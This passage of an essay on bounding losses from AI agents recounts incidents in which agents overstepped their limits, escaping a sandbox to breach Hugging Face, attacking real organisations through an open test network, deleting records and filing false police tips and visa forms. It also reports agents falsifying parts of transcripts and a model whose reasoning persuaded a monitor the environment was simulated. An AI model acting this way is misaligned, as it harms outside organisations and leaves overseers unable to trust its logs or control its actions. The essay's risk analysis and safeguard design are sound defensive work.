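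Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. A log that the agent can alter is therefore not reliable evidence that a limit held. The researchers had six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and didn't check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

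### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, so the intended limit existed only in the prompt.

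The models got into the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour, before the registry's security checks removed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

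Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had false information about where they were. After a longer investigation, it withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. The internal model had stopped once it realised its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

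An agent's good conduct would have been a weak backup for failed access limits in Anthropic's simulated replication. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The task was to carry out a cyberattack, so these figures don't apply to an agent that issues refunds, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Real forms and a lost television season

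In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases, which it considers much less serious. An agent working on example tasks sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the agent's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but Anthropic did not discover the incident for 72 days. In another test, the instructions told the model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete false visa applications on a US government website. Anthropic has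 since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The same month, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats their estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally, after an investigation, that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI.

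The case is therefore weak evidence about agents but better evidence about recovery. TV4's programme director said Mastiff's backup had failed, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived. Whoever or whatever deleted the edit, Mastiff can rebuild the season from that footage but has to pay for the editing again.

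### How the limits failed

A single incident can involve several of these failures. PocketOS had the first three.

| What went wrong | Cases | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions were broader than the principal believed | PocketOS's token for web domains | Use the token to try forbidden actions on a disposable copy |
| Credentials were within reach | The token on the developer's machine; Hugging Face passwords and tokens exposed online | Search everything the agent can read for working credentials |
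| Backups shared the fate of the original | PocketOS's volume and its backups | Delete a test copy, then restore it |
| Isolation was not isolation | OpenAI's package service; Anthropic's open connection | Try to connect to the outside before each test |
| An instruction stood in for a limit | Anthropic's web forms | Ask what would happen if the agent ignored the instruction |

Mastiff may belong in the third row, but TV4 hasn't explained why the backup failed. The AISI runs don't belong in the table because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access.

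In several cases, the loss was smaller because of a protection that the agent's operator hadn't set up and that didn't depend on the limit that had failed. Railway's offsite copies saved PocketOS's data, the software registry removed the harmful package, and a spam filter stopped the false tip.

### How often do limits hold?

We can't answer that question from these incidents, because they came to light when something went wrong. When a payment system refuses an excessive refund, it doesn't make the news. Many failures probably go unreported as well. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

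Even Anthropic's large searches don't show how often isolation fails. Its first review found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and the total came to 7, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic counted far more transcripts that had little to do with the problem. Calculating a failure rate for isolation would require knowing how many environments were supposed to be closed and how many of them were open, including those where the agent did no harm.

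Like AISI's runs, the laboratory cases came from unusually demanding conditions, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent that can finish its work honestly has less reason to look for ways around its access limits.

These cases show that configuring an access limit does not guarantee that it holds, even at companies with expert security teams. A principal therefore has to allow for failure without knowing how likely it is.

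### The bound with failure included

Let B be the cap, q the probability that the limit fails during the period, and M the average loss beyond the cap when it does. The loss is at most B unless the limit fails. To get the average, split every loss at the cap. The part up to the cap can't exceed B, and the part beyond it is zero unless the limit fails:

E(L) = E(loss up to the cap) + q × M

E(L) ≤ B + q × M

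Suppose the cap is $5,000, the limit has a 0.1% chance of failing, and a failure would cost another $2 million. The extra expected loss is

0.001 × $2,000,000 = $2,000

and the expected loss can't exceed $7,000. The largest possible loss is no longer $5,000. It is whatever the agent could cause without the limit, which may be more than $2,005,000, since M is an average.

The probability, like the cap, has to be stated for a specific period. If the 0.1% applies to a month, the online shop's expected monthly loss rises from $1,492.50 to $3,492.50, and more than half of that comes from an event the cap was supposed to rule out. If the 0.1% applies to each day, it adds $60,000 to the expected loss over a 30-day month.

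The extra term also changes which improvements are worth paying for. Lowering the shop's daily cap from $5,000 to $2,500 saved an average of $375 a month, while halving a monthly failure probability of 0.1% would save an average of $1,000 a month. Halving that probability would barely change the 95% value at risk, but it would reduce the 95% expected shortfall by about $20,000.

The shop can't estimate q, the monthly probability that the limit fails, from news reports. It can instead calculate the highest q it could accept. If it will accept an extra $200 a month in expected loss, and a failure would cost $2 million, q must be at most 1 in 10,000. The shop still needs a figure for M, the loss if the limit fails. If the limit protects the customer file or the power to make promises, M may have no known ceiling, and then the formula can't bound the expected loss either.

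### Tests and independent limits

Access limits are easier to test than agents because a permission check normally returns the same result for the same request. PocketOS could have discovered its problem by trying to delete an empty volume with the domain token. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped find the open connection sooner. Testers should check access limits using the agent's own credentials, from the environment where it works, and repeat the checks after every change to the system.

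Tests of access limits mostly find mistakes in configuration. OpenAI had validated its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that its tests had not found. Like any clean record, a long run of refused requests is limited evidence that the sandbox is secure, because an agent searching for a flaw won't choose its requests at random. OpenAI is now investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously probe the isolation with simulated attacks. These tests imitate the threat better, but they still can't prove that no flaw is left.

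A second limit can protect against flaws that no test has found:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose the shop's bank enforces its own limit, which the payment system's login can't change, and this limit fails in 1 of every 20 cases where the first one fails. The probability that no limit holds drops from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the extra expected loss falls from $2,000 to $100. If the agent could change both limits with the same login, the second would usually fail along with the first, and adding it would reduce the expected loss by almost nothing. Two limits are independent only if no single password, program or mistaken belief can defeat both. OpenAI describes its new network controls similarly, saying that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not by itself be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

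Monitoring can serve as a second limit if it can stop an agent and doesn't rely on what the agent says. OpenAI found that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, but they were not running on those tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company had also failed to act on several earlier warnings. Anthropic's results are less reassuring, because one of its new types of monitor, which also reads the reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching a new one.

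The second limit also has to be fast enough to stop the loss. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That could have stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face, which went on for days, but it would have been far too slow for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. A forced delay or a backup under a separate login protects much better against a deletion that fast.

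## Whether losses from many agents can be added up

A company that knows the expected loss, the chance of failure and the worst case for each of its 50 agents still has to work out what they could cost together. It can add some of these figures without knowing how the agents affect one another, but other combined figures depend heavily on how often agents fail at the same time.

### What adds

Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a month. They may fail independently, or a shared flaw may make them all fail in the same month.

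| | Sum of the 50 separate figures | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 50% | 39.5% | 1% |
| 95% value at risk | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $100,000 | $23,100 | $100,000 |
| Maximum loss | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Expected losses add, however the failures depend on one another:

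E(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) = E(L₁) + E(L₂) + … + E(Lₙ)

If the agents always fail together, the company has a 1% chance of losing $500,000, which averages $5,000, the same as for independent agents.

This rule assumes that the losses add up. If one agent deletes the order database and another deletes its backup, the company loses far more than the sum of what each deletion would cost alone. The company has to list the double deletion as a separate harm mode, and its probability does depend on how often the agents fail together.

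Each agent's loss figure must also be measured while the agent works alongside the others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary study by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, models agents that partly copy their peers' average behaviour. If each agent passes on a share λ of that average, the average harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without copying, so it doubles when λ is one half. Tests of each agent alone would not show this increase.

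The chance that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(any agent fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The two sides are equal only if no two agents ever fail in the same month. In the table, the sum is 50% and the true figure is lower in both cases. With 100 such agents the sum would be 100%, so the bound would be useless.

Worst-case bounds add too, but the total may count the same asset twice. Suppose the shop's refund agent can reach the $60,000 in the main account and order data worth $2,000, while a purchasing agent can reach the same account and $8,000 of supplier credit. The separate bounds are $62,000 and $68,000, which add up to $130,000, but counting the account once gives $70,000. Separate caps can be added even when they apply to the same account, so if each agent has its own cap of $5,000 a day, the two can lose $10,000 from it in a day.

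The sum of the individual bounds can also be too low. If one agent drafts payments and another approves them, neither can cause a loss alone, but together they can empty the account. Adding the bounds is therefore valid only if each one holds regardless of what the other agents do.

Values at risk don't add, as the earlier pair of agents with separate figures of zero showed.

### Agents that fail together

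How often agents fail together depends partly on whether they use the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave 6,000 tasks to two agents that both ran mistral-small-24b, a small model. The first agent handed its work to the second, and a program checked whether each followed a fixed set of rules. The first failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second 37.2%.

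| | If failures were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fails | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Assuming the agents fail independently was too pessimistic for jobs in which both have to succeed, but far too optimistic for jobs in which one backs up the other. When the first agent failed, the second succeeded in only 8% of cases, compared with the 63% that independence would imply.

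Some of this overlap could come from the handover, because bad work from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues had agents work separately on the same tasks, pairs with the same model failed together in about 83% of the cases where either failed, compared with 90% in the handover. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap in the handover from 90% to between 74% and 79%. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no reliable further difference. The tasks were hard for these models and a broken rule is not necessarily a loss, so the percentages don't apply to the shop. They are still a good reason not to multiply two failure rates when one agent checks another.

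A larger fleet doesn't dilute a shared failure. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a simple model in which each agent has losses of its own, averaging μ, and a shared event with probability p costs every agent M. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

μ + M × p / α

where α is the share of worst outcomes, such as 5%, and p is no larger than α. Their numerical example has no units, but in dollars it could be an average of $150 a month from each agent's own errors and a 3% chance of an event that costs every agent $1,000. The expected loss is $180 per agent, while the expected shortfall approaches $150 + $1,000 × 0.03 / 0.05 = $750. For 1,000 agents, that is about $750,000 in the worst 5% of months. Without the shared event, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and the figure would approach $150 per agent.

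The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the event hits every agent, and Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration. Real shared events may hit only some agents. They can also start outside the software, unlike in Gen Re's scenario, where someone poisoned the coding assistant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the examples of a court ruling that expands liability for many otherwise unconnected businesses at once, and a vendor that suddenly withdraws a model they all depend on.

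### The irreversibility budget

Agents can also exceed a company's limit together without any of them failing. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line and allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a supplier's price jumps, all 50 agents sensibly decide to buy at once.

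The proposed remedy is a budget that all the agents share. Each action uses up an amount equal to the 95% quantile, or value at risk, of its residual loss. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the recovery varies, and the 95% quantile of the loss is 52% of the value. A $15,000 order therefore has an average residual loss of $3,750 but uses up $7,800 of the budget.

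Software that the agents can't control keeps the accounts in three steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before an order goes out, the software checks its charge against the budgets of the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the whole company. If the charge fits within all three, the software sets it aside in all three at once. Otherwise it refuses the order or passes it to a person.
2. **Confirm.** Once the order has gone through, the reserved amount counts as spent.
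3. **Cancel.** If the agent drops the order, or the company successfully reverses it, the charge goes back into the budgets.

As in Chen's system, two agents can't spend the same remaining budget, and an agent can't lower its charge by calling a non-refundable payment refundable. The software charges any action it doesn't recognise at the highest rate that could apply.

A company could avoid a shared account by dividing the $250,000 equally among the agents, but each would then have only $5,000. That is less than the charge for one $15,000 order, which is about the median order size in the simulation.

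#### Fifty buyers in a simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler divided the day into 1,000 short steps. In each ordinary step, each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. During a 50-step burst after the price alert, this rose to 5%. Together, the agents would make about 24 proposals outside the burst and 125 during it. They compared the shared budget with individual checks, which limited only the size of each order and how often each agent could buy.

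| Agents | Average loss with individual checks | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times the tolerance) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | About $120,000 |

With 50 agents, the individual checks approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. It never did so with the shared budget, although by the paper's calculation, zero failures in 300 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%.

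The factor of 48 is less alarming than it looks, because the loss is about $12,000 per agent in each of the larger fleets and the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew. The company could also have seen the risk by adding up the caps, since one maximum order from each of 50 agents comes to $2.5 million. But the simulation shows how easily people can miss the combined risk if they approve each agent separately.

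The shared budget kept losses well below the tolerance because it counted each order as if it would turn out badly, while most turned out better. When the budget was full, the average loss was 48% of it (0.25 / 0.52). This safety margin also blocked some useful purchases. All the ordinary orders before the burst went through, but only 14% of the orders in the burst went through, and later ordinary orders had to wait for a new budget. Letting a person approve up to 50 further actions restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of exposure that someone had knowingly accepted.

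Stopping all the agents once losses reached $250,000 was simpler and worked almost as well if the company saw every loss immediately. If it saw losses 50 steps late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, the shared budget let through only $459,000, however finely they split it.

#### When the budget failed

All these results depend on correct charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also broke the charges in several ways and counted the runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance:

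| What went wrong | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges were half what they should have been | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers counted as refundable | 77% |
| The price alert also cut average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with charges corrected after 5 of the burst's 50 steps | 39% |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, and doubling the budget led to overruns in 33% of runs in a separate test. With charges halved, a full budget allows an average loss of 96% of the tolerance, so a little bad luck is enough to exceed it. Overcharging is also harmful, but people notice it sooner than undercharging, which causes no complaints until the losses arrive. When charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value, and someone would surely have complained.

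When the labels were wrong, the colluding agents moved $1.0 million. The software is meant to assign the labels itself, so this failure requires a mistake in the registry it uses or a corrupted tool description. The company still has to trust whoever maintains the registry.

The drop in recovery is the hardest problem because it can happen even when every label is correct. If 50 agents buy the same goods at the peak and the company has to resell them all at once, each order loses more than it would have lost alone. Orders in the burst lost 75% of their value on average, but the software still charged only 52% to the budget. A budget filled entirely with such orders would show $250,000 in charges, while the average loss would be about $360,000. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately; after a delay of 10 steps, it was no better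 than leaving them unchanged.

Because the charges are values at risk, they also leave out any loss with a probability below 5%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that values at risk can't safely be added and say the design could use another measure, such as expected shortfall.

#### Do agents act alike?

The case for a shared budget is stronger if agents often take the same action at the same time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested whether they do, using 38,452 recorded runs from the public tests τ-bench and AgentDojo. Across repeated attempts at 165 τ-bench tasks, the outside action taken, such as a refund or a deletion, depended largely on the task rather than the individual agent. In AgentDojo, they looked at 35 planted instructions, each of which reached at least 20 agents working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same instruction took the same kind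 of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

This is good evidence that a shared context can make agents act alike. The τ-bench result is unsurprising, though, since competent agents should do the same thing when given the same task. The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents had different jobs, although some matches may have come from the jobs themselves. Neither test measures how often a company's agents meet the same trigger, so I don't think the data support Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's conclusion that this is the common case.

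Nagaraj and Lee, however, describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models were less likely than people to copy the crowd. The experiment repeated a study of financial professionals with language models as the traders. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the people. They copied more when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying was profitable. A company can therefore probably influence how much its agents imitate one another, but agents that ignore the crowd will still all buy if the same price alert gives each of them a good reason to.

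The budget's success in 300 runs is evidence that the accounting works when the charges are right. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler built those charges from the same distributions that produced the losses, while a real company would have to estimate them. They didn't test refunds in the simulation, and they measured the software's speed on one computer, without the coordination that several computers would need. They consider the main unsolved problem to be setting charges that allow for dependence.

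### Containment along a chain

Agents also hand work to other agents, which may hand it on again. Adding up the worst cases along such a chain would count most assets several times, because each agent gets its access from the one before. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids this overcounting by proving that, under certain rules, the set of resources an agent can reach never grows when it delegates.

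The rules apply to access and to a budget:

- Software outside the agents gives each new agent only the access that its role allows *and* the previous agent already had.
- Each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for how much damage it could lead to, and the score is the same for every agent.
- An agent's budget ceiling can't be higher than that of the agent before it.
- Whatever the chain has already used counts against the new agent's budget too.

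An agent can reach a resource only if it has access and the score fits within the rest of its budget. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.72 for a customer record. Suppose a coordinator has access to all three, has a ceiling of 0.90, and has already used 0.14. Muruaga's default lowers the ceiling by 30% at each step:

| Agent | Ceiling | Left after the 0.14 already used | Can reach |
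|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.90 | 0.76 | Calendar, document, customer record |
| Its helper | 0.63 | 0.49 | Calendar, document |
| The helper's own helper | 0.44 | 0.30 | Calendar |

The proof repeats this comparison at each step. The new agent's access is part of the old agent's access, and its remaining budget is no larger than the old agent's, so it can reach only what the old agent could already reach. An attacker who takes over the last agent can use that agent's own access to reach only the calendar. However, the theorem doesn't require the 30% reduction. With equal ceilings and equal access, all three agents could reach the same resources.

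The theorem's most useful consequence for a principal is that the chain can't reach any asset the coordinator can't, so the worst-case bound can count the coordinator's reachable assets once. But the theorem covers only a single chain. When a coordinator has several helpers, they still can't reach any additional assets, but their spending can add up. Ten helpers with separate caps of $5,000 a day on the same account can lose $50,000 a day unless they also share a cap.

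Muruaga tested the rules in 99 invented scenarios with two to eight steps of delegation, and the software gave the expected answer in all of them, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76. This is useful evidence that the program follows its rules, but little evidence of how well people would set the scores and roles in a real company. Muruaga notes that the proofs have not been machine-checked and that the paper has no data from production use.

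Like the ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose, Muruaga's system bans certain combinations of permitted actions within a session, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. On a set of 544 attempts to steal data, the full list of bans blocked every one, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing from the list. The bans don't prevent harm from a single permitted action, and 60.4% of such attacks succeeded even with the full list. An attacker can also read the file in one session and send it in another, because the system starts a new record for each session.

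The theorem also doesn't limit what an agent can persuade another to do. A compromised helper can turn the coordinator into a confused deputy by sending it a plausible request. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second way for compromise to spread. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and passwords, and persuades another 0.4. With either route alone, the outbreak would die out because each agent would affect fewer than one other on average. With both routes, each agent affects an average of 1.2 others, and an outbreak in a large, randomly connected fleet can spread to about 31% of the agents. This assumes that a persuaded agent can then compromise others by both routes. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, the outbreak dies out in this example.

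### Why 0.81 is not a share of the damage

Gooen's *Delegation Risk* takes a different approach to chains and multiplies trust scores. In the research assistant, the human's trust in the coordinator is 0.95, and the coordinator's trust in the deployer is 0.85:

0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075

Gooen concludes that about 19% of the potential damage from the deployer passes up to the human, but his calculation doesn't include damage. In *Risk Inheritance Algorithms*, he explains the multiplication by treating each stage as a filter that lets through part of the "good intent". On that reading, 0.81 is the chance that the human's instruction survives both stages, and 0.19 is the chance that something goes wrong. If the deployer then releases malicious code that costs $1,000,000, the human loses $1,000,000, not $190,000.

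His own total is also inconsistent with the 19%, because it includes the deployer's whole expected loss of $1,100. He was right to include all of it, since expected losses add. At 19%, the deployer would contribute only $212, and the total for the research assistant would fall from $1,770 to $882. The rule also fails when trust is perfect at both stages, because it implies that none of the damage would reach the human, although she would still have to pay for every bug.

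The 19% also cannot replace the probabilities in the table of harm modes. Those probabilities already account for the deployer's failures, so multiplying them by the trust scores would adjust for those failures twice.

Even as a probability, the product needs an assumption. *Core Concepts* recommends multiplication as the default because each delegation is an independent risk, and calls it conservative. Gooen also gives other rules, and with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 they produce quite different answers:

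| Rule | Result | As the chance that both stages work |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then take off 10% for length | 0.50 | Almost the lowest value possible |
| Multiply | 0.56 | Correct if the stages are independent |
| Take the lower score | 0.70 | The highest value possible |
| Take the harmonic mean | 0.75 | Impossible |

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which Bhardwaj and colleagues use for chains of agents, limit the chance that every stage works. For two stages, that chance can't exceed the lower score or fall below the sum of the scores minus one. With scores of 0.95 and 0.85, the range is only 0.80 to 0.85, so assuming independence makes little difference. The assumption matters much more in long chains. Ten stages with scores of 0.95 have a 0.60 chance of all working if they are independent, but without that assumption the chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

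A principal can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the second stage succeeds when the first has succeeded. Multiplying that rate by the first stage's success rate gives the exact probability that both succeed. In the experiment with two copies of the same model, the second agent succeeded in 62.9% of all tasks but in 98.6% of those where the first had succeeded.

The human bears all of the deployer's damage unless the company can recover some of the loss or someone else has agreed to cover it. The 19% would be the right share if, for instance, the deployer's vendor had agreed to reimburse the other 81%.

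## Setting separate limits for one deployment: a worked example

Even a single agent needs several limits. The retailer in this example is invented, and so are its figures. It uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund tasks a month and expects four kinds of loss:

| Harm mode | How often | Cost each time | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 50 a month | $60 | $3,000 |
| Manipulated refund (a customer tricks the agent) | 2 a month | $500 | $1,000 |
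| Runaway loop (the agent keeps paying until someone stops it) | Once in 200 months | $40,000 | $200 |
| Disclosure of customer data | Once in 2,000 months | $3 million | $1,500 |
| Total | | | $5,700 |

The total comes to 57 cents a task, but the evidence is much better for some rows than for others. After six months, the retailer's records contain about 300 wrong refunds, enough to estimate their rate to within about 12%. They contain only about 12 manipulated refunds, so the true rate could be as low as one a month or as high as three and a half. The retailer has never had a runaway loop or a disclosure, so it has guessed how often they happen. It will never be able to check its guess of one disclosure every 2,000 months (167 years) from its own records.

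### The largest loss

The payment system lets the agent pay out at most $20,000 in any 24 hours, and the retailer expects to cut off its access within two days of the start of any fault. Bad refunds of every kind come out of the same allowance, so together they can't cost more than

$20,000 × 2 = $40,000

This bound covers one incident and depends on someone noticing it in time. A loop that uses up the whole cap is hard to miss because honest customers stop getting their money. A fault that wastes $2,000 a day is much easier to miss, but after 20 days it will have cost just as much, so the retailer also needs an alarm for slow losses.

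No cap limits the loss from leaked customer records. The retailer holds 300,000 records and estimates that each would cost it $10 if leaked, or $3 million in total. The number of records is a maximum, but the $10 is a guess about what customers, courts and regulators would do. Adding the $40,000 limit on payments brings the total to $3.04 million, but the payment system enforces only that limit.

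### Two safeguards with nearly the same average saving

The retailer considers two safeguards. A second check of every refund would catch half of the wrong ones, saving $1,500 a month. A restriction on the database would release at most 1,500 customer records to the agent in any 24 hours, which is plenty for the 330 or so it needs. In two days a leak could then reach 3,000 records, costing $30,000 instead of $3 million. At one disclosure in 2,000 months, that is an average of $15 a month:

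With the check: $5,700 − $1,500 = $4,200

With the restriction: $5,700 − $1,500 + $15 = $4,215

| | No safeguard | Check refunds | Restrict records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per month | $5,700 | $4,200 | $4,215 | $2,715 |
| 95% value at risk, about | $5,500 | $3,900 | $5,500 | $3,900 |
| 95% expected shortfall, about | $40,000 | $38,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Largest estimated loss | $3,040,000 | $3,040,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

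(The two middle rows assume that harms occur independently at steady rates and that every small loss costs exactly $60 or $500.)

A retailer that looked only at expected loss would choose the check, which is better by $15 a month. The check has a larger advantage on value at risk, because the two rare events together have only a 0.55% chance a month and so fall beyond the 5% threshold. The restriction is far better on expected shortfall and largest loss.

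A saving of $1,500 over 10,000 tasks covers a check that costs up to 15 cents a task. That is probably too little for an employee to review every refund, but it may be enough for software to do so. The restriction saves money on average if it costs less than $1,485 a month, but the retailer may have good reason to pay more. As Brown writes in *How Cyber Resilience Tolerates Losses Within Limits*, risk is relative to the cash a company has on hand. If the retailer has $500,000 in reserve, a $3 million disclosure could bankrupt it, while a $70,000 loss would be painful but affordable.

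The $70,000 also depends on someone noticing the leak within two days, which may be optimistic. Delegation Risk Framework's *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, a page on Gooen's site, quotes a 2023 IBM average of 204 days to identify a data breach. At 1,500 records a day, the agent could copy all 300,000 in that time. A stricter rule would release a record only while that customer has an open request. The agent would then see about 68,000 records in 204 days, and leaking them would still cost $680,000. The retailer therefore needs a way to detect leaks as well as a limit on reading.

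### A limit for each measure

The retailer first rules out any arrangement whose largest possible loss exceeds its reserves. It must therefore adopt the restriction, regardless of how much that saves on average. It then compares the average costs of the remaining options and decides against the check, because the cheapest one it can find costs 20 cents a task. Its expected loss is now $4,215 a month.

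It sets each limit somewhat above the current estimate or, for payments and records, at the cap that software enforces:

| Measure | Limit and period | Owner | Stop the agent if | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5,000 a month | Head of customer service | More than 65 wrong refunds or 5 manipulated ones occur in a month | Every quarter and after each change of model |
| 95% expected shortfall | $15,000 a month | Head of finance | One incident costs more than $10,000 | After any incident or near miss that casts doubt on the rare probabilities |
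| Refund payments | $20,000 in any 24 hours, $40,000 per incident | Head of finance | A test payment above the cap succeeds, or a drill to cut off access takes more than two days | After any change to the payment system or the agent's logins |
| Customer records | 1,500 in any 24 hours, 3,000 per incident | Head of security | A test query gets past the cap, or records turn up outside the company | After any change to the database; cost per record once a year |

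The first row needs a trigger that differs from the limit, because nobody can observe an expected loss. A month that costs $6,000 doesn't prove that the average has risen above $5,000. The retailer can instead count wrong refunds and manipulated refunds, with a trigger for each. If the underlying rates haven't changed, one of the two counts will exceed its trigger by chance in about 3.4% of months, or once every two and a half years. If the rate of wrong refunds doubled, their count would almost certainly exceed its trigger in the first month. If the rate of manipulated refunds doubled, their count would exceed its trigger in only about one month in five, so the retailer should also review manipulated refunds case by case.

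In the last two rows, by contrast, software enforces the limits, and the triggers test whether it does. A single failed test stops the agent, because $40,000 is no longer a bound once a payment has exceeded the cap.

Stopping means revoking the agent's logins and giving its tasks to employees. Suppose the agent saves the retailer $10,000 a month compared with employees, before any losses. A false alarm that keeps it idle for three days then costs $1,000, little enough that the owners needn't hesitate to stop it. Restarting it and raising a limit should be harder. GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, says an organisation's ultimate risk owner is typically its board or chief executive. At the retailer, any of the three owners can stop the agent, but only the chief executive can raise a limit.

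The limits can't be traded against each other. If bad refunds have cost only $1,000 by the 20th of the month, that is no reason to raise the agent's daily cap. The table covers only the harm modes on the retailer's list.

### Changing the rare probabilities tenfold

The retailer guessed the probabilities of the loop and the disclosure, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table changes both probabilities together and keeps the common losses the same.

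| Per month | Ten times rarer | As estimated | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, no safeguard | $4,170 | $5,700 | $21,000 |
| Average saving from the check | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Average saving from the restriction | $148.50 | $1,485 | $14,850 |
| Expected loss with the restriction | $4,021.50 | $4,215 | $6,150 |
| 95% expected shortfall with the restriction, about | $6,000 | $10,000 | $44,000 |
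| Largest estimated loss with the restriction | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

On average, the check saves ten times as much as the restriction in the first column and a tenth as much in the last. A retailer that chose between them by average saving would therefore be relying on a number it had guessed. The rule about reserves gives the same answer in all three columns.

Without the restriction, whether the agent is worth using also depends on how likely the rare events are. With savings of $10,000 a month, the retailer comes out $4,300 a month ahead on the original estimates but loses $11,000 a month if the rare events are ten times as likely. With the restriction, the agent is worth using in every column, as long as the restriction doesn't cost too much. If the whole customer file can leak, one disclosure every 517 months is enough to cancel the agent's benefit. If only 3,000 records can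 leak, it would take about one every five months. I think this is the best argument for the restriction, because the retailer can be fairly confident that disclosures happen less than once every five months but has no idea whether they happen less than once every 517.

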